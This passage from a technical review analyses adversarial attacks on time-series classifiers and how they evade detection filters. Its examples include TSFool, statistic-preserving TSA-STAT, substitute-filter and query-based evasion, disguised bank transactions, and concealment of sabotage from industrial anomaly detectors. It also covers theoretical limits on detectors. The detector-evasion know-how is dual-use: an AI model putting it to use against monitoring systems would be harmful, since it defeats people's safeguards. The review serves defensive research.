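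Kim and colleagues count any wrong prediction on a series that passes the filter as a successful attack, including errors the classifier would have made anyway. This favours the interval attack, because a series that is already misclassified can pass the filter with little or no change. They also don't report how many original series the filter rejected. A filter can stop nearly all FGSM attacks by rejecting most of its input, and training on three attacks together could make it more likely to do so.

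### Staying close to other series of the same class

Wang, Du and colleagues (2022), in *TSFool*, argue that the smallest perturbation is not always the best hidden one. A small change can move a series away from the rest of its class, while a slightly larger one might leave it looking typical. They measure this with a camouflage coefficient. If $m_i$ is the average series of the original class and $m_j$ that of the class the classifier wrongly predicts, the coefficient is

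$$C(x') = \frac{\|x' - m_i\|/d_i}{\|x' - m_j\|/d_j}$$

$d_i$ and $d_j$ are the average distances of each class's members from its centre. If both are 2, a series at distance 3 from its original class's centre and 5 from the other's has a coefficient of $1.5/2.5 = 0.6$. A value below 1 means the perturbed series still fits its original class better.

TSFool targets recurrent networks. It first builds a simplified model of how the network's internal state changes with the input, then looks for real series that the network misclassifies but the simplified model gets right. For each one, it finds the nearest series of the same class that the network classifies correctly. It blends the misclassified series into the correctly classified one until the prediction is about to change, then adds a little noise to change it. Because both series belong to the same class, the result should look like a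 member of that class. The method requires that the network already misclassify some real series.

On ten UCR datasets, TSFool succeeded 87.8% of the time with an average coefficient of 0.81, while PGD succeeded 76.8% of the time with a coefficient of 0.99. But TSFool selects which series to attack, and PGD was run on all of them. When Wang and colleagues ran PGD on only the series TSFool had selected, its success rate rose to 81.0% and its coefficient fell to 0.87, so part of TSFool's advantage came from selecting the series.

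Wang and colleagues also tested whether four general-purpose anomaly detectors would flag the attacked series. HopSkipJump, one of the attacks they compared, uses only the classifier's predictions.

| Attack | One-class SVM | Isolation forest | Local outlier factor | LSTM detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 49% | 54% | 70% | 71% |
| HopSkipJump | 16% | 11% | 23% | 51% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 13% | 12% | 7% | 34% |
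| TSFool | 10% | 8% | 13% | 32% |

The percentages are the share of attacks each detector caught. TSFool was the hardest to detect in three of the four columns, but only by a small margin over the Carlini and Wagner attack. PGD's perturbations were more than four times as large as those of the other three attacks, relative to the range of the data, which probably explains most of its higher detection rates. The detectors were also a weak test, because they look for unusual series in general. A discriminator trained on examples of TSFool might detect something more specific, such as the masked noise it adds at the end.

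### Preserving summary statistics

An attacker could also try to keep fixed the statistics that a filter might compute. Belkhouja and Doppa (2022), in *Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features*, do this with an attack called TSA-STAT. It requires each chosen statistic $S_i$ to stay within a limit of its original value:

$$|S_i(x') - S_i(x)| \le \varepsilon_i$$

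The statistics are the mean, the standard deviation, the root mean square and either skewness, which measures the asymmetry of the values, or kurtosis, which measures how often extreme values occur. The attack changes the series with a polynomial, such as $x'_t = a_{0,t} + a_{1,t}x_t + a_{2,t}x_t^2$, and adjusts the coefficients by gradient descent so that the classifier outputs a chosen wrong class while the statistics stay close to their original values. The same coefficients can be reused on other series. On two sets of motion-sensor recordings, the attack produced the chosen class at least 70% of the time in most tests, including some against classifiers hardened by training on other attacks.

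Belkhouja and Doppa did not test TSA-STAT against a detector, and it may not evade one based on jaggedness, because none of the statistics it preserves depends on the order of the values. Shuffling a smooth series would make it extremely jagged without changing any of these statistics. Adding an alternating perturbation of ±0.1 to a long, smooth, z-normalised series hardly changes its mean and raises its standard deviation by only about 0.5%, so a filter that relied on these statistics would probably miss BIM as well. Belkhouja and Doppa considered autocorrelation, which depends on order, but left it out of the final set after testing which constraints the attack could satisfy reliably.

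### Hiding in forecasting data

Recent attacks on forecasting models use similar ideas, but their detectability is mostly untested. Luszczynski's work on share prices, described earlier, is an exception. *Fre-CW* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) notes that high-frequency noise can expose an attack by spoiling a series' natural smoothness. It adds a penalty for changing the input's frequency spectrum, which should discourage a sawtooth. But it combines this penalty with a second frequency term that pulls the forecast towards the attacker's target, and the evaluation measures only how close the forecast gets, so the results can't show whether the penalty makes the attack harder to detect.

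When a model reads a stream in overlapping windows, the measurement for noon might appear in dozens of them. An attack that treats each window separately will usually change that measurement by a different amount each time. In *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, Su, Bao and Zhang (2026) identify this inconsistency as a trace. They avoid it by requiring the change to be the same in every window, and they choose the change by combining the gradients from all the windows. Under this restriction, their attack raised the mean squared error of traffic forecasts by 9.5% on average over four models, compared with 3.1% for BIM.

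They measured forecasting error and did not run a detector, but the inconsistency they describe would be easy to check for. A defender could keep the previous window and compare its overlapping values with those in the next window. Any mismatch would reveal tampering without a trained discriminator. An attacker who changes the data once, before the system divides it into windows, would pass this check.

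## Attackers who cannot see the filter

The adapted attacks of Sokerin and colleagues follow the discriminator's gradient, so a defender might try to stop them by keeping the discriminator secret. How much this helps depends on what the attacker can still learn. An attacker who knows roughly how the defender trained the filter can train a similar one and attack that instead. An attacker who can submit series can see which ones the system refuses. An attacker who doesn't know the filter exists will attack only the classifier, but may still get past the filter.

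### Evading a substitute filter

The attacker builds a substitute filter the same way the defender built the real one, by collecting similar series, attacking the classifier, and training a discriminator $D'$ to separate the originals from the attacked copies. The attacker then searches for a perturbation that fools the classifier and passes $D'$. The perturbation will pass the real filter $D$ only if the two filters respond to similar traces.

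With linear models, we can work out how similar they have to be. Let $g$ be the direction that fools the classifier fastest, and let $v$ and $v'$ be the directions that raise the logits of $D$ and $D'$ fastest, all of length 1. Suppose both filters overlap equally with the classifier, so that $g \cdot v = g \cdot v' = c$, and write $\rho = v \cdot v'$ for their overlap with each other. The attacker removes from $g$ the part that lies along $v'$, which leaves $g - c\,v'$. A step in this direction makes progress $1 - c^2$ against the classifier and raises the real filter's logit by $c(1-\rho)$. The rise per unit of progress is therefore

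$$\frac{c\,(1-\rho)}{1-c^2}$$

while for an attack that ignores the filter it is $c$. The table uses $c = 0.6$.

| Overlap $\rho$ between the two filters | Rise in the real filter's logit | Rise if the attacker ignores the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 0.94 | 0.60 |

At $\rho = c^2 = 0.36$, the filters share only their response to $g$, and the substitute is useless. At lower $\rho$, evading the substitute makes the attack easier for the real filter to detect. An attacker who expects a mismatch can compensate by pushing the substitute's score far below the threshold, but this requires a larger perturbation.

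Attacking a substitute detector worked well on images of handwritten digits. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, the attacker and the defender each train a copy of Metzen and colleagues' detector on a different half of the data. When the attacker knew the classifier, 84% of attacks on the substitute also succeeded against the defender's detector. Pushing the attacks further past the substitute's decision boundary raised this to 98% but made the perturbations 28% larger.

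The same paper tests a classifier with an extra output class for perturbed images, and reports identical results for a separate detector that reads the raw image, as $D$ reads the raw series. When the attacker could not see the defended model, the attack succeeded 98% of the time with perturbations of average length 5.3, compared with 2.26 when the attacker had the model's parameters. Nearly all of this difference comes from hiding the classifier, because attacks transferred between two classifiers without detectors already had an average length of 5.1.

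Other image experiments favour the defender. In *Detecting Patch Adversarial Attacks with Image Residuals* (2020), the attacker knew the detector's training data and its decisions on that data, and trained a small network that matched those decisions with 98% accuracy. Attacks built on this substitute always fooled the classifier, but only 15.22% of them also passed the real detector. Two detectors can evidently agree on nearly all ordinary inputs and still disagree on inputs designed to evade one of them. Copying how the defender built its detector may work better than copying the detector's decisions, but these two papers differ in too many other ways to settle that.

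*Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) also reports that attacks transfer poorly, in this case from a 32-layer network to a 56-layer one. But fewer than 15% of the attacks, which were on small photographs, fooled the second classifier, so the result is better evidence about the effect of hiding a classifier than of hiding a detector. *Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) studies a different task, recognising AI-generated images. It finds that detectors are highly vulnerable to attacks built on a substitute model, even when the attacker knows neither the training data nor the detection method.

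No published study seems to have measured how well attacks transfer between independently trained time-series discriminators. Sokerin and colleagues report results only for an attacker who has the real filter. Attacks might transfer well, because gradient-sign attacks leave a sawtooth in almost any series, and two filters trained on them would probably both learn to detect it. But with a dataset as small as Coffee, an attacker and defender who split the data would have 14 training series each, and their filters could easily learn different accidental features.

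The closest experiment on time series tests a different kind of detector. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (2019) studies an attacker who wants to hide a physical fault or sabotage from a monitoring system. The system uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses sensor readings and rebuilds them, and raises an alarm when the rebuilt readings differ too much from the originals. An attacker who knew nothing about this detector trained another autoencoder, which effectively disguised the readings as normal within milliseconds. The attack also ran in real time on an industrial testbed. The attacker did not also have to fool a classifier, which would have made the task harder.

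Baronov and colleagues describe their generated perturbations as transferable, but each generator was trained by attacking the classifier it was tested on or by imitating attacks on that classifier. The generators' success against classifiers with a different architecture is therefore not evidence that the perturbations would work on an unseen model. A more promising approach is to train several substitute models and evade all of them at once. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) describes this strategy for classifiers, and Sokerin and colleagues suggest combining gradients from several models as future work.

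### Learning from refusals

A pipeline that rejects some inputs behaves like a classifier with one extra class, "rejected". An attacker who can submit series therefore gets a label for each one and can train a substitute model on those labels. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) used a similar method against two commercial image and data classification services. With 800 queries, it achieved misclassification rates of 96.19% on Amazon's service and 88.94% on Google's. Neither attack involved a filter, but the method needs only the labels.

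The attacker can also skip the substitute and search directly. *ReLATE+* describes the Boundary Attack, which starts from an input that the classifier already gets wrong and gradually shrinks the perturbation while keeping the prediction wrong. To adapt it to a filtered pipeline, the attacker would also undo any step that led to a refusal:

1. Take the series $x$ to be disguised and a real series $z$ that the classifier assigns to another class. The filter will usually accept $z$, because it is an original.
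2. Submit the blend $(1-\lambda)x + \lambda z$, starting with $\lambda = \tfrac{1}{2}$.
3. If the system accepts the blend and still gives the wrong class, reduce $\lambda$. Otherwise, increase it.
4. Halve the remaining range of $\lambda$ each time.

After ten queries, the attacker has narrowed $\lambda$ to a range of about one-thousandth, provided the outcome changes only once between $x$ and $z$. A blend of two smooth series is also smooth, so a filter based on jaggedness has little to detect. But the blend must also stay within the perturbation budget. If $x$ and $z$ differ by 1.5 at some time step, a budget of $\varepsilon = 0.1$ requires $\lambda$ to be below 0.067, and at such a small $\lambda$ the classifier may have returned to the right class. The attacker would then have to continue with smaller changes to individual values. None of the time-series studies described above tries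 this joint search, so the number of queries it needs is unknown.

Searching this way takes many queries for every series. An attacker with many series to disguise could instead collect a set of successful perturbations once and train a generator to imitate them. Baronov and colleagues trained generators this way on perturbations from iFGSM, though they did not select the perturbations for passing a filter. On Strawberry, their largest dataset, the best generators nearly matched iFGSM, but on PowerCons and GunPoint some performed worse because they had few training examples.

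### SimBA's random steps

Sokerin and colleagues tested one query attack, the random-step SimBA. The attacker must see the probability of the true class after every change, not just the class label. To include the discriminator loss in the attack, the attacker must also see the filter's numerical score, which there would be no reason to expose.

The team trained discriminators on 500-step SimBA attacks and scored the attack after at least 1,300 iterations, or once Efficiency had passed 0.9. The discriminators were much harder to train than those for gradient attacks, and adding their loss did little to help the attack. Sokerin and colleagues suggest that random changes leave no regular pattern for a discriminator to learn. For some classifiers, SimBA also needed an excessive number of iterations to work.

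But randomness alone doesn't make a perturbation smooth. An isolated change of 0.1 disturbs three second differences and adds 0.06 to the sum of their squares. Ten such changes to a flat series of 150 values, with the measurement noise of 0.02 used in the earlier examples, would raise the smoothness measure $s$ about 2.7-fold. A statistic computed directly from the series might therefore catch an attack that these networks missed, especially if SimBA changed many values. We can't check this against the experiment because the starting step size given in the paper, 300, is presumably a misprint. On normalised data, it would move a value by 300 standard deviations.

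If a discriminator has not learned to recognise an attack, an attacker gains little from consulting it, but it also offers little protection against the plain version of the attack. Sokerin and colleagues report the SimBA scores only in a graph, so it is hard to tell how much of the problem came from a weak filter and how much from a weak attack.

### Disguised bank transactions

Even an attack that doesn't account for the filter can be very hard to detect, as Fursov, Morozov and colleagues (2021) show in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records*. They used records from three financial institutions. Each client is represented by a sequence of transactions, and each transaction has a merchant category (such as a pharmacy or a cash machine), an amount and a time. Two of the four datasets, Age 1 and Age 2, are used to predict the client's age group. The third is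 used to predict whether the client will leave the bank, and the fourth, Scoring, whether the client will default on a loan.

These data are not a time series in quite the same sense as a heart trace, because categories can't move up or down by a small $\varepsilon$. The attacker instead replaces a few transactions or appends new ones to the end. Fursov and colleagues trained the target classifier on 65% of the data and gave the attacker a substitute trained on the other 35%. They compared two ways of choosing the false transactions:

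- Their version of FGSM picks a transaction at random and moves its embedding, the vector that represents its category inside the network, along the sign of the gradient. It then switches to the category with the nearest vector.
- Sampling Fool uses a masked language model, a network trained to fill in hidden items in a sequence. The attack hides some transactions at random, draws at least 100 sets of replacements from the model, and keeps the set that most misleads the substitute classifier.

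Hiding the classifier made the attack much weaker. On the Scoring dataset, the target's accuracy was 86% before the attack. Using FGSM to replace transactions lowered it to 67% when the attacker used a substitute model, but to 2% when the attacker used the target's own gradients. The paper's text calls this measure accuracy, but its formula counts unchanged predictions. Fursov and colleagues say that changing no more than two transactions fools a model at least 80% of the time, but in their main black-box results only one attack on one dataset reaches that rate.

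As a defence, they trained a recurrent network to distinguish attacked sequences from real ones. The table gives its accuracy on balanced data and, in brackets, the average number of transactions each attack replaced or added.

| Attack | Age 1 | Age 2 | Client leaving | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling Fool, replacing | 50% (12.9) | 62% (5.2) | 66% (14.8) | 42% (5.7) |
| Sampling Fool, appending | 99.8% (2) | 98.6% (2) | 96.7% (2) | 98.8% (6) |
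| FGSM, replacing | 49% (1.8) | 95% (3.5) | 80% (8.7) | 95% (8.4) |
| FGSM, appending | 100% (4) | 99.5% (4) | 99.1% (4) | 100% (6) |

Fursov and colleagues conclude that a trained detector repels most attacks but that sequences sampled from a language model are harder to detect. Their results support the second point when the attack replaces transactions, but not when it appends them. On the Age 1 dataset, the discriminator did no better than chance when Sampling Fool changed about 13 transactions in sequences that averaged 86, but it detected the same attack nearly every time when the attack appended transactions instead.

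### Why sampled replacements are hard to detect

If the language model had learned the real patterns of spending perfectly, we could hide one transaction in a real sequence, replace it with a random draw from the model, and get a sequence that follows the same distribution as real ones. A discriminator would have no difference between the distributions to detect, so it could do no better than chance. Sampling Fool's model is imperfect, and the attack keeps the most misleading candidates instead of random ones. Its sequences should therefore still differ from real ones, but the difference may be small.

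On Age 1, the team measured how plausible the attacked sequences were by their perplexity under a language model, which is lower for more plausible sequences. Perplexity was 4.28 when Sampling Fool replaced transactions and 4.71 when FGSM did, and these were the two attacks that the discriminator could not detect on this dataset. When the attacks appended transactions instead, perplexity was 6.01 for Sampling Fool and 17.76 for FGSM. The FGSM replacements probably seemed plausible because the attack changed fewer than two transactions per sequence.

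The appended samples were much less realistic than one would expect from a language model. Only 58% of them belonged to a category already in the client's history, compared with 80% of the replacements. For categories drawn uniformly at random, the figure was 47% and the perplexity was 7.49, not far from the appended samples. One likely reason is that the team sampled at a high temperature, which flattens the model's probabilities and makes rare categories more common. Appended transactions are also always in the same position, which the discriminator can learn to check. An attack that uses a language model can therefore still be detected if its samples don't fit the client's habits.

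The appended FGSM transactions leave a more obvious trace. The attack used only 8% of the available categories, because a few of them have an unusually strong effect on the classifier. A discriminator can do well by learning to recognise those few.

A bank client can make new purchases but can't normally rewrite old ones, so appending transactions is the realistic attack. As Fursov and colleagues point out, this is also the attack that the discriminator detects easily. That is encouraging for the defender, but nobody adapted the appended transactions to evade the filter, and an attacker could easily start by lowering the sampling temperature.

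The poor results for replacements may also reflect a weak discriminator. Its 42% accuracy on Scoring is unlikely to be chance if the test used anything like the 1,000 attacked sequences generated for the main experiments. It could happen if some originals were in the training set and their attacked copies were in the test set, since a network that had memorised an original would label its copy as real. This is only a guess, because the paper does not describe how the team divided the sequences.

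### A competition with hidden defences

*Designing an attack-defense game* (Zaytsev, Kovaleva and colleagues, 2023) describes a later competition on the same kind of data, in which attackers faced live opponents. The attack track had 58 participants and the defence track had 42. The models predicted loan defaults from sequences of 300 transactions, and an attacker could change up to ten per client. The organisers scored models by ROC AUC, here the probability that a random defaulter receives a higher risk score than a random client who repays.

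When participants had the model's parameters, the best attack cut its AUC from 0.69 to about 0.25, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. In the tournament, attacks on other participants' unknown models lowered AUC by about 0.05 on average. Zaytsev and colleagues conclude that concealing the model is the most effective defence, and estimate that attackers can break a leaked model in about two weeks.

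Secrecy protected a model less when attackers could guess what kind it was. In later tests, an attack guided by a basic recurrent network cut that network's AUC from 0.70 to 0.40, but cut the AUC of a model built from decision trees only from 0.74 to 0.72. Random changes did almost as much damage to the second model, lowering its AUC to 0.73. More generally, the organisers found that attacks did a lot of damage when the attacker's model resembled the target, but only about as much as random changes did when the two had different architectures.

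The winning defence team also used a trained filter, but it removed suspicious transactions instead of rejecting the whole sequence. The most damaging attack on a five-model ensemble without the filter lowered its AUC from 0.752 to 0.535. With the filter, the same attack lowered the AUC only from 0.753 to 0.716, and the filter barely reduced performance on clean data. However, none of the listed attacks used the filter's output, and the team had trained it on attacks that may have overlapped with those in the test. The results therefore show that a filter can help against attackers who ignore it, but they don't establish whether keeping it secret mattered.

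### Choosing when to attack

An attacker can also make detection harder by choosing when to perturb the input. The INTARG attack of Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues works on a live stream of power readings and keeps only a rolling buffer of recent data. At each step, it computes a prediction interval, the range in which the next value should fall. If the interval is among the widest tenth of recent intervals, the attack perturbs the input with FGSM, BIM or BIM with momentum. It needs the forecasting model's gradients but does not use the detector.

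The paper says these are the moments when the model is most confident, but a wide interval normally means the model is uncertain. The attack therefore probably targets volatile periods, such as peaks in demand. Targeting them could help hide the attack, since perturbations stand out less where a series is already changing quickly.

The detector estimates local intrinsic dimensionality, a measure of how the distances from an input to its nearest neighbours grow. It is not a discriminator like $D$. The table gives its $F_1$ score (lower is worse) for attacks with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ on data scaled to $[0, 1]$.

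| Attack | Household data, INTARG | Household data, baseline | Pecan Street data, INTARG | Pecan Street data, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.165 | 0.369 | 0.226 | 0.279 |
| BIM | 0.248 | 0.434 | 0.232 | 0.261 |
| BIM with momentum | 0.018 | 0.581 | 0.231 | 0.244 |

INTARG was harder to detect in every comparison, but on the Pecan Street data, which cover 25 houses, the differences were small at this budget. The $F_1$ scores are also low. If a tenth of the inputs are attacked, a detector that flags everything scores 0.18, so the detector was hardly useful against INTARG even where it scored higher. The comparison is fair only if both attacks perturbed the same share of inputs, because $F_1$ depends on that share. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues say they matched the attack rates, but they also describe the baseline as attacking every time step.

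They attribute the low scores to many false alarms and say that the detector still catches a large fraction of the attacks. It can't have done so where it got its lowest score, an $F_1$ of 0.018. At an attack rate of 10%, a score that low means that the detector caught at most about a tenth of the attacks, however many false alarms it raised.

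## How far any filter can go

The attacks described so far beat particular filters, but two general results limit what any filter can do. The first gives the highest accuracy any filter can reach against a given attack. The second shows that a filter withstanding every perturbation up to a given size would give the defender a way to classify perturbed inputs correctly, which researchers have found very hard to do.

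### The best possible discriminator

Suppose a filter rejects every series in some set $A$. Let $P_0(A)$ be the share of original series that fall in $A$, which is the false alarm rate, and $P_1(A)$ the share of attacked series that do, which is the detection rate. As before, the filter's accuracy on a balanced test set is $\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + P_1(A) - P_0(A)\big)$. The largest difference that any set can give is the total variation distance between the two kinds of series:

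$$V = \max_A \big(P_1(A) - P_0(A)\big) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x |p_1(x) - p_0(x)|$$

For continuous values, an integral replaces the sum. $V$ is 0 if attacked and original series have the same distribution and 1 if their distributions don't overlap. No filter's accuracy can exceed $(1+V)/2$. To reach this limit, a filter must reject exactly the series that are more probable with an attack than without one. The ideal discriminator, $D = p_1/(p_0+p_1)$, does this with a threshold of 0.5.

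Suppose that series come in four degrees of jaggedness and a defender has trained a filter on the first of two attacks.

| | Smooth | Slightly jagged | Jagged | Very jagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 60% | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| First attack | 5% | 15% | 30% | 50% |
| Second attack | 50% | 30% | 12% | 8% |

For the first attack, $V = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.55 + 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.45) = 0.65$. The best filter rejects the two most jagged groups. It catches 80% of attacks, rejects 15% of originals and is 82.5% accurate. The same filter catches only 20% of the second attack, so its accuracy falls to 52.5%. Retraining would hardly help, because $V$ is 0.10 for the second attack and even the best filter would be only 55% accurate.

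Reducing each series to a few features, such as sample entropy, can't raise the limit. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026), a paper on detecting changed conditions in share markets, uses the general inequality that $V$ for any fixed function of the data is at most $V$ for the data themselves. In the example, $V$ for the second attack would fall from 0.10 to 0.05 if the filter could only tell the two smoother groups from the two rougher ones. Features can still help in practice, because a discriminator trained on a few dozen series is far from ideal.

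Measured accuracy gives only a lower limit on $V$. The small network that Pialla and colleagues trained rejected BIM series 24 percentage points more often than originals, so $V$, averaged over their datasets, must be at least about 0.24 for that attack. It could be much higher, because another filter might have done better.

The same bound is common in research on detecting AI-generated text and images. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) repeats the result that the detection rate can exceed the false alarm rate by at most $V$. If $V$ is 0.1 and the defender allows 1% false alarms, the filter can catch at most 11% of attacks. The paper adds that writers differ, so a detector doesn't face a single distribution of human text. A filter for heart traces has the same problem because patients differ too.

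Pooling evidence across series can make attacks detectable even when $V$ is small. If $n$ independent series are either all original or all attacked, a result in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) implies that the distance between the two kinds of batch is at least $1 - 2e^{-nV^2/2}$. With $V = 0.1$ and $n = 1{,}000$, that is 0.987, so an ideal test could identify the attacked batch more than 99% of the time. But overlapping windows from one sensor aren't independent, and pooling doesn't help when only ten of 10,000 series are attacked.

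### What the attacker's choice of distribution allows

The defender's data determine $p_0$, but the attacker chooses $p_1$, so high accuracy against BIM doesn't guarantee high accuracy against a different attack. The attacker may not always be able to make $V$ small, however, because the perturbed series must also fool the classifier and stay within the budget.

Suppose that any two originals from different classes differ by more than $\varepsilon$ at some time step. Consider a filter that has access to every original and its class, and rejects an input if an original from a class other than the predicted one lies within $\varepsilon$ of it. This filter catches every successful attack, because the attacker started from such an original. It rejects an original only if the classifier misclassifies it. With a 95% accurate classifier, its false alarm rate would be 5%, so $V$ between originals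 and successful attacks would be at least 0.95.

The statistical limit doesn't rule out a very good filter when the classes are far enough apart. But such a filter is difficult to build because it would have to determine which class lies near every possible input. A defender who could do that could classify perturbed series directly.

### From a robust filter to a robust classifier

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, shows that this connection holds for every filter. Call a filtered pipeline robust on an original $x$ of class $y$ if it accepts $x$ and classifies it correctly, and if it either rejects or correctly classifies every series within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$. Given such a pipeline, a defender can build a classifier that never rejects anything and is robust at distance $\varepsilon/2$. For an input $x'$, the classifier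 works as follows:

1. Run the pipeline on $x'$. If it returns a class, return that class.
2. If it rejects $x'$, search all series within $\varepsilon/2$ of $x'$ for one that the pipeline accepts, and return the class of that series.
3. If there is none, guess.

To see why this works, suppose an attacker has moved $x$ by at most $\varepsilon/2$ to get $x'$. If the pipeline accepts $x'$, the class is right, because $x'$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. If the pipeline rejects $x'$, the search must find something, because $x$ itself is within $\varepsilon/2$ of $x'$ and the pipeline accepts it. The search may find some other series $z$ first, but by the triangle inequality

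$$d(x, z) \le d(x, x') + d(x', z) \le \frac{\varepsilon}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon$$

The pipeline accepts $z$ and correctly classifies every accepted series within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, so it assigns $z$ the class $y$. Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, which can correct half as many errors as they can detect.

The search can be impractically slow. For a series of 128 values, trying three values at each time step would mean checking about $10^{61}$ series. The theorem is useful mainly for judging whether a claim is plausible, because the new classifier needs no more training data than the pipeline did.

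The argument also works in reverse. Given a classifier that is robust at $\varepsilon/2$, a defender can reject any input if the classifier assigns a different class to some series within $\varepsilon/2$ of it. Suppose this filter accepted a misclassified $x'$ within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. The point halfway between them would have the same wrong class, because it is within $\varepsilon/2$ of $x'$. But it is also within $\varepsilon/2$ of $x$, where the classifier is right, so the filter must reject $x'$. The filter also rejects any original that lies close to a class boundary.

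### Checking published claims

Tramèr applied the theorem to 14 published image detectors. He calculated a robust accuracy from each detector's reported error rates by subtracting the false alarm rate, the share of attacks missed and the classifier's ordinary error rate from 100%. For 12 of the 14, the result was higher than the best known classifier achieved at half the budget. One CIFAR-10 detector implied a classifier with 75% robust accuracy, when the best known one had 30%.

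Most of these detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks, which probably explains the gap. Even a test with an adaptive attack can be unconvincing. One detector tested on handwritten digits reportedly withstood adaptive attacks with a budget larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class. An attacker with that budget could often submit a real image of the other digit.

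Results for defences with a mathematical guarantee closely match the theorem. One such detector had a robust accuracy of 37%, and one such classifier had 39% at half the detector's perturbation budget. With both budgets doubled, the detector had 32% and the classifier 33%.

The same check works for time series when the cap applies to each value. On a balanced test set, the false alarm rate and the share of attacks missed add up to twice the filter's error rate. If the classifier makes 5% errors, the 97% accuracy that Abdu-Aguye and colleagues reached on their best dataset would imply a robust accuracy of at least 89% at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and therefore that a classifier exists with 89% robust accuracy at 0.05. The best average that Kim and colleagues report for BIM, 87%, would imply 69%. These figures cover only the attacks tested. They would be strong claims if they covered every attack,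 since BIM at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ lowered an undefended network's accuracy by 57 points on average. The time-series studies also offer no established record for robust classifiers to compare them with.

A strong detector would be less surprising if slow classifiers could be robust where fast ones are not. Tramèr knew of no way to gain robustness from extra computation and pointed to evidence that a lack of data limits robustness. On CIFAR-10, training on attacked images already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the training set, and the failures occur on new images. A shortage of data would be worse on a dataset as small as Coffee.

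*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) qualifies this by proving that a defence that computes more after seeing the input can be strictly stronger than any fixed, published model. The proof concerns generative tasks and rests on several cryptographic assumptions, so although it shows that extra computation can help in principle, it isn't evidence that any particular detector works.

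### When the attacker can also change the timing

The proof needs a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. The largest change to any single value obeys it, but dynamic time warping (DTW), a popular way to compare time series, does not. DTW stretches two series in time so that similar shapes line up. It pairs every value in one series with at least one value in the other, keeping the order, and takes the smallest total difference any such pairing gives. It would be a natural way to limit an attacker who can delay or stretch parts of a signal.

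*Time Warp Edit Distance with Stiffness Adjustment for Time Series Matching* gives an example with the series (1), (1, 2) and (1, 2, 2). The first is at distance 1 from the second, because the 1 has to pair with the 2. The second is at distance 0 from the third, because its 2 can pair with both 2s. But the first is at distance 2 from the third, more than 1 + 0. In the reduction, the search could therefore find an accepted series within $\varepsilon/2$ of $x'$ but more than $\varepsilon$ from $x$, where the pipeline has no guarantee.

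A weaker version of the theorem survives. Lemire (2008), in *Faster Retrieval with a Two-Pass Dynamic-Time-Warping Lower Bound*, proves that for series of equal length $T$

$$\mathrm{DTW}_p(x,z) \le c\,\big(\mathrm{DTW}_p(x,x') + \mathrm{DTW}_p(x',z)\big), \qquad c = \min(2w+1,\,T)^{1/p}$$

Here $w$ is the largest allowed time gap between paired values, and $p$ sets how their differences are combined ($p=1$ sums them, and $p=2$ takes the root of the summed squares). A search of radius $r$ can find a series up to $2cr$ from $x$, so $r$ must be at most $\varepsilon/(2c)$. For a series of 150 values with a typical $w$ of 15, the classifier is robust only at $\varepsilon/62$ for $p=1$ and about $\varepsilon/11$ for $p=2$. If DTW instead takes the largest difference between paired values, $c$ is 1 and the full theorem holds.

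How often the triangle inequality fails depends on the data. Lemire drew 100,000 triples from each of three kinds of artificial series and found no violations in white noise or in a standard set of simple shapes. In random walks, 20% of triples violated the inequality for $p=1$ and 15% for $p=2$. Even if violations were rare, the proof would still fail, because the attacker chooses $x'$ and can look for a triple that violates the inequality.

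Detection under DTW is still not easy. DTW never exceeds the ordinary distance between two series, since leaving the timing alone is one of the allowed pairings. A filter that is robust to every change within a DTW budget is therefore also robust to every change within the same budget of ordinary distance. Tramèr's theorem applies in full to these ordinary changes, so such a filter would still give the defender a classifier robust to them at $\varepsilon/2$.

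### Attacks on image detectors

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten image detectors from seven papers. Every detector failed against an attacker who had its parameters. The table shows how much larger the average perturbation, measured by its L2 norm, had to be to evade five of them.

| What the detector uses | Images | Without detector | With detector | Increase |
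|---|---|---|---|---|
| An extra output class for attacked images | Digits | 2.05 | 2.26 | 10% |
| A separate network that reads the image | Digits | 2.05 | 2.31 | 13% |
| A network that reads the classifier's inner layers (Metzen and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 | 34% |
| Disagreement between randomly thinned copies of the classifier | Digits | 2.05 | 3.68 | 80% |
| Density of the classifier's final features | Digits | 2.05 | 3.81 | 86% |

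The second row is closest to the discriminators in this report. Carlini and Wagner conclude that detectors that use a second network were the least effective type they tested. On CIFAR-10, the second network did badly even against attacks that weren't designed to evade it. When it caught 70% of the adversarial images, it also rejected 40% of the originals.

A filter can depend on an incidental feature of the data. One detector checked for unusual activity in the least important principal components, the directions in which images vary least. It worked on images of digits, but only because nearly all the originals have black borders, which standard attacks change slightly. On CIFAR-10, original and attacked images showed no such difference. A time-series filter could depend on padding in the same way if the series were padded with zeros to equal length.

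A weak attack can easily make a filter look stronger than it is, as the test of the randomly thinned classifier shows. In the first attempt, the detector caught 60% of the attacked digits. The attack's loss function varied too much in size for the search to work well, and when Carlini and Wagner replaced it, 98% of attacks succeeded. So where Sokerin and colleagues' adapted attack did poorly, as it did on a few combinations such as the recurrent network on PowerCons, the filter may be strong or the attack may need a different loss function.

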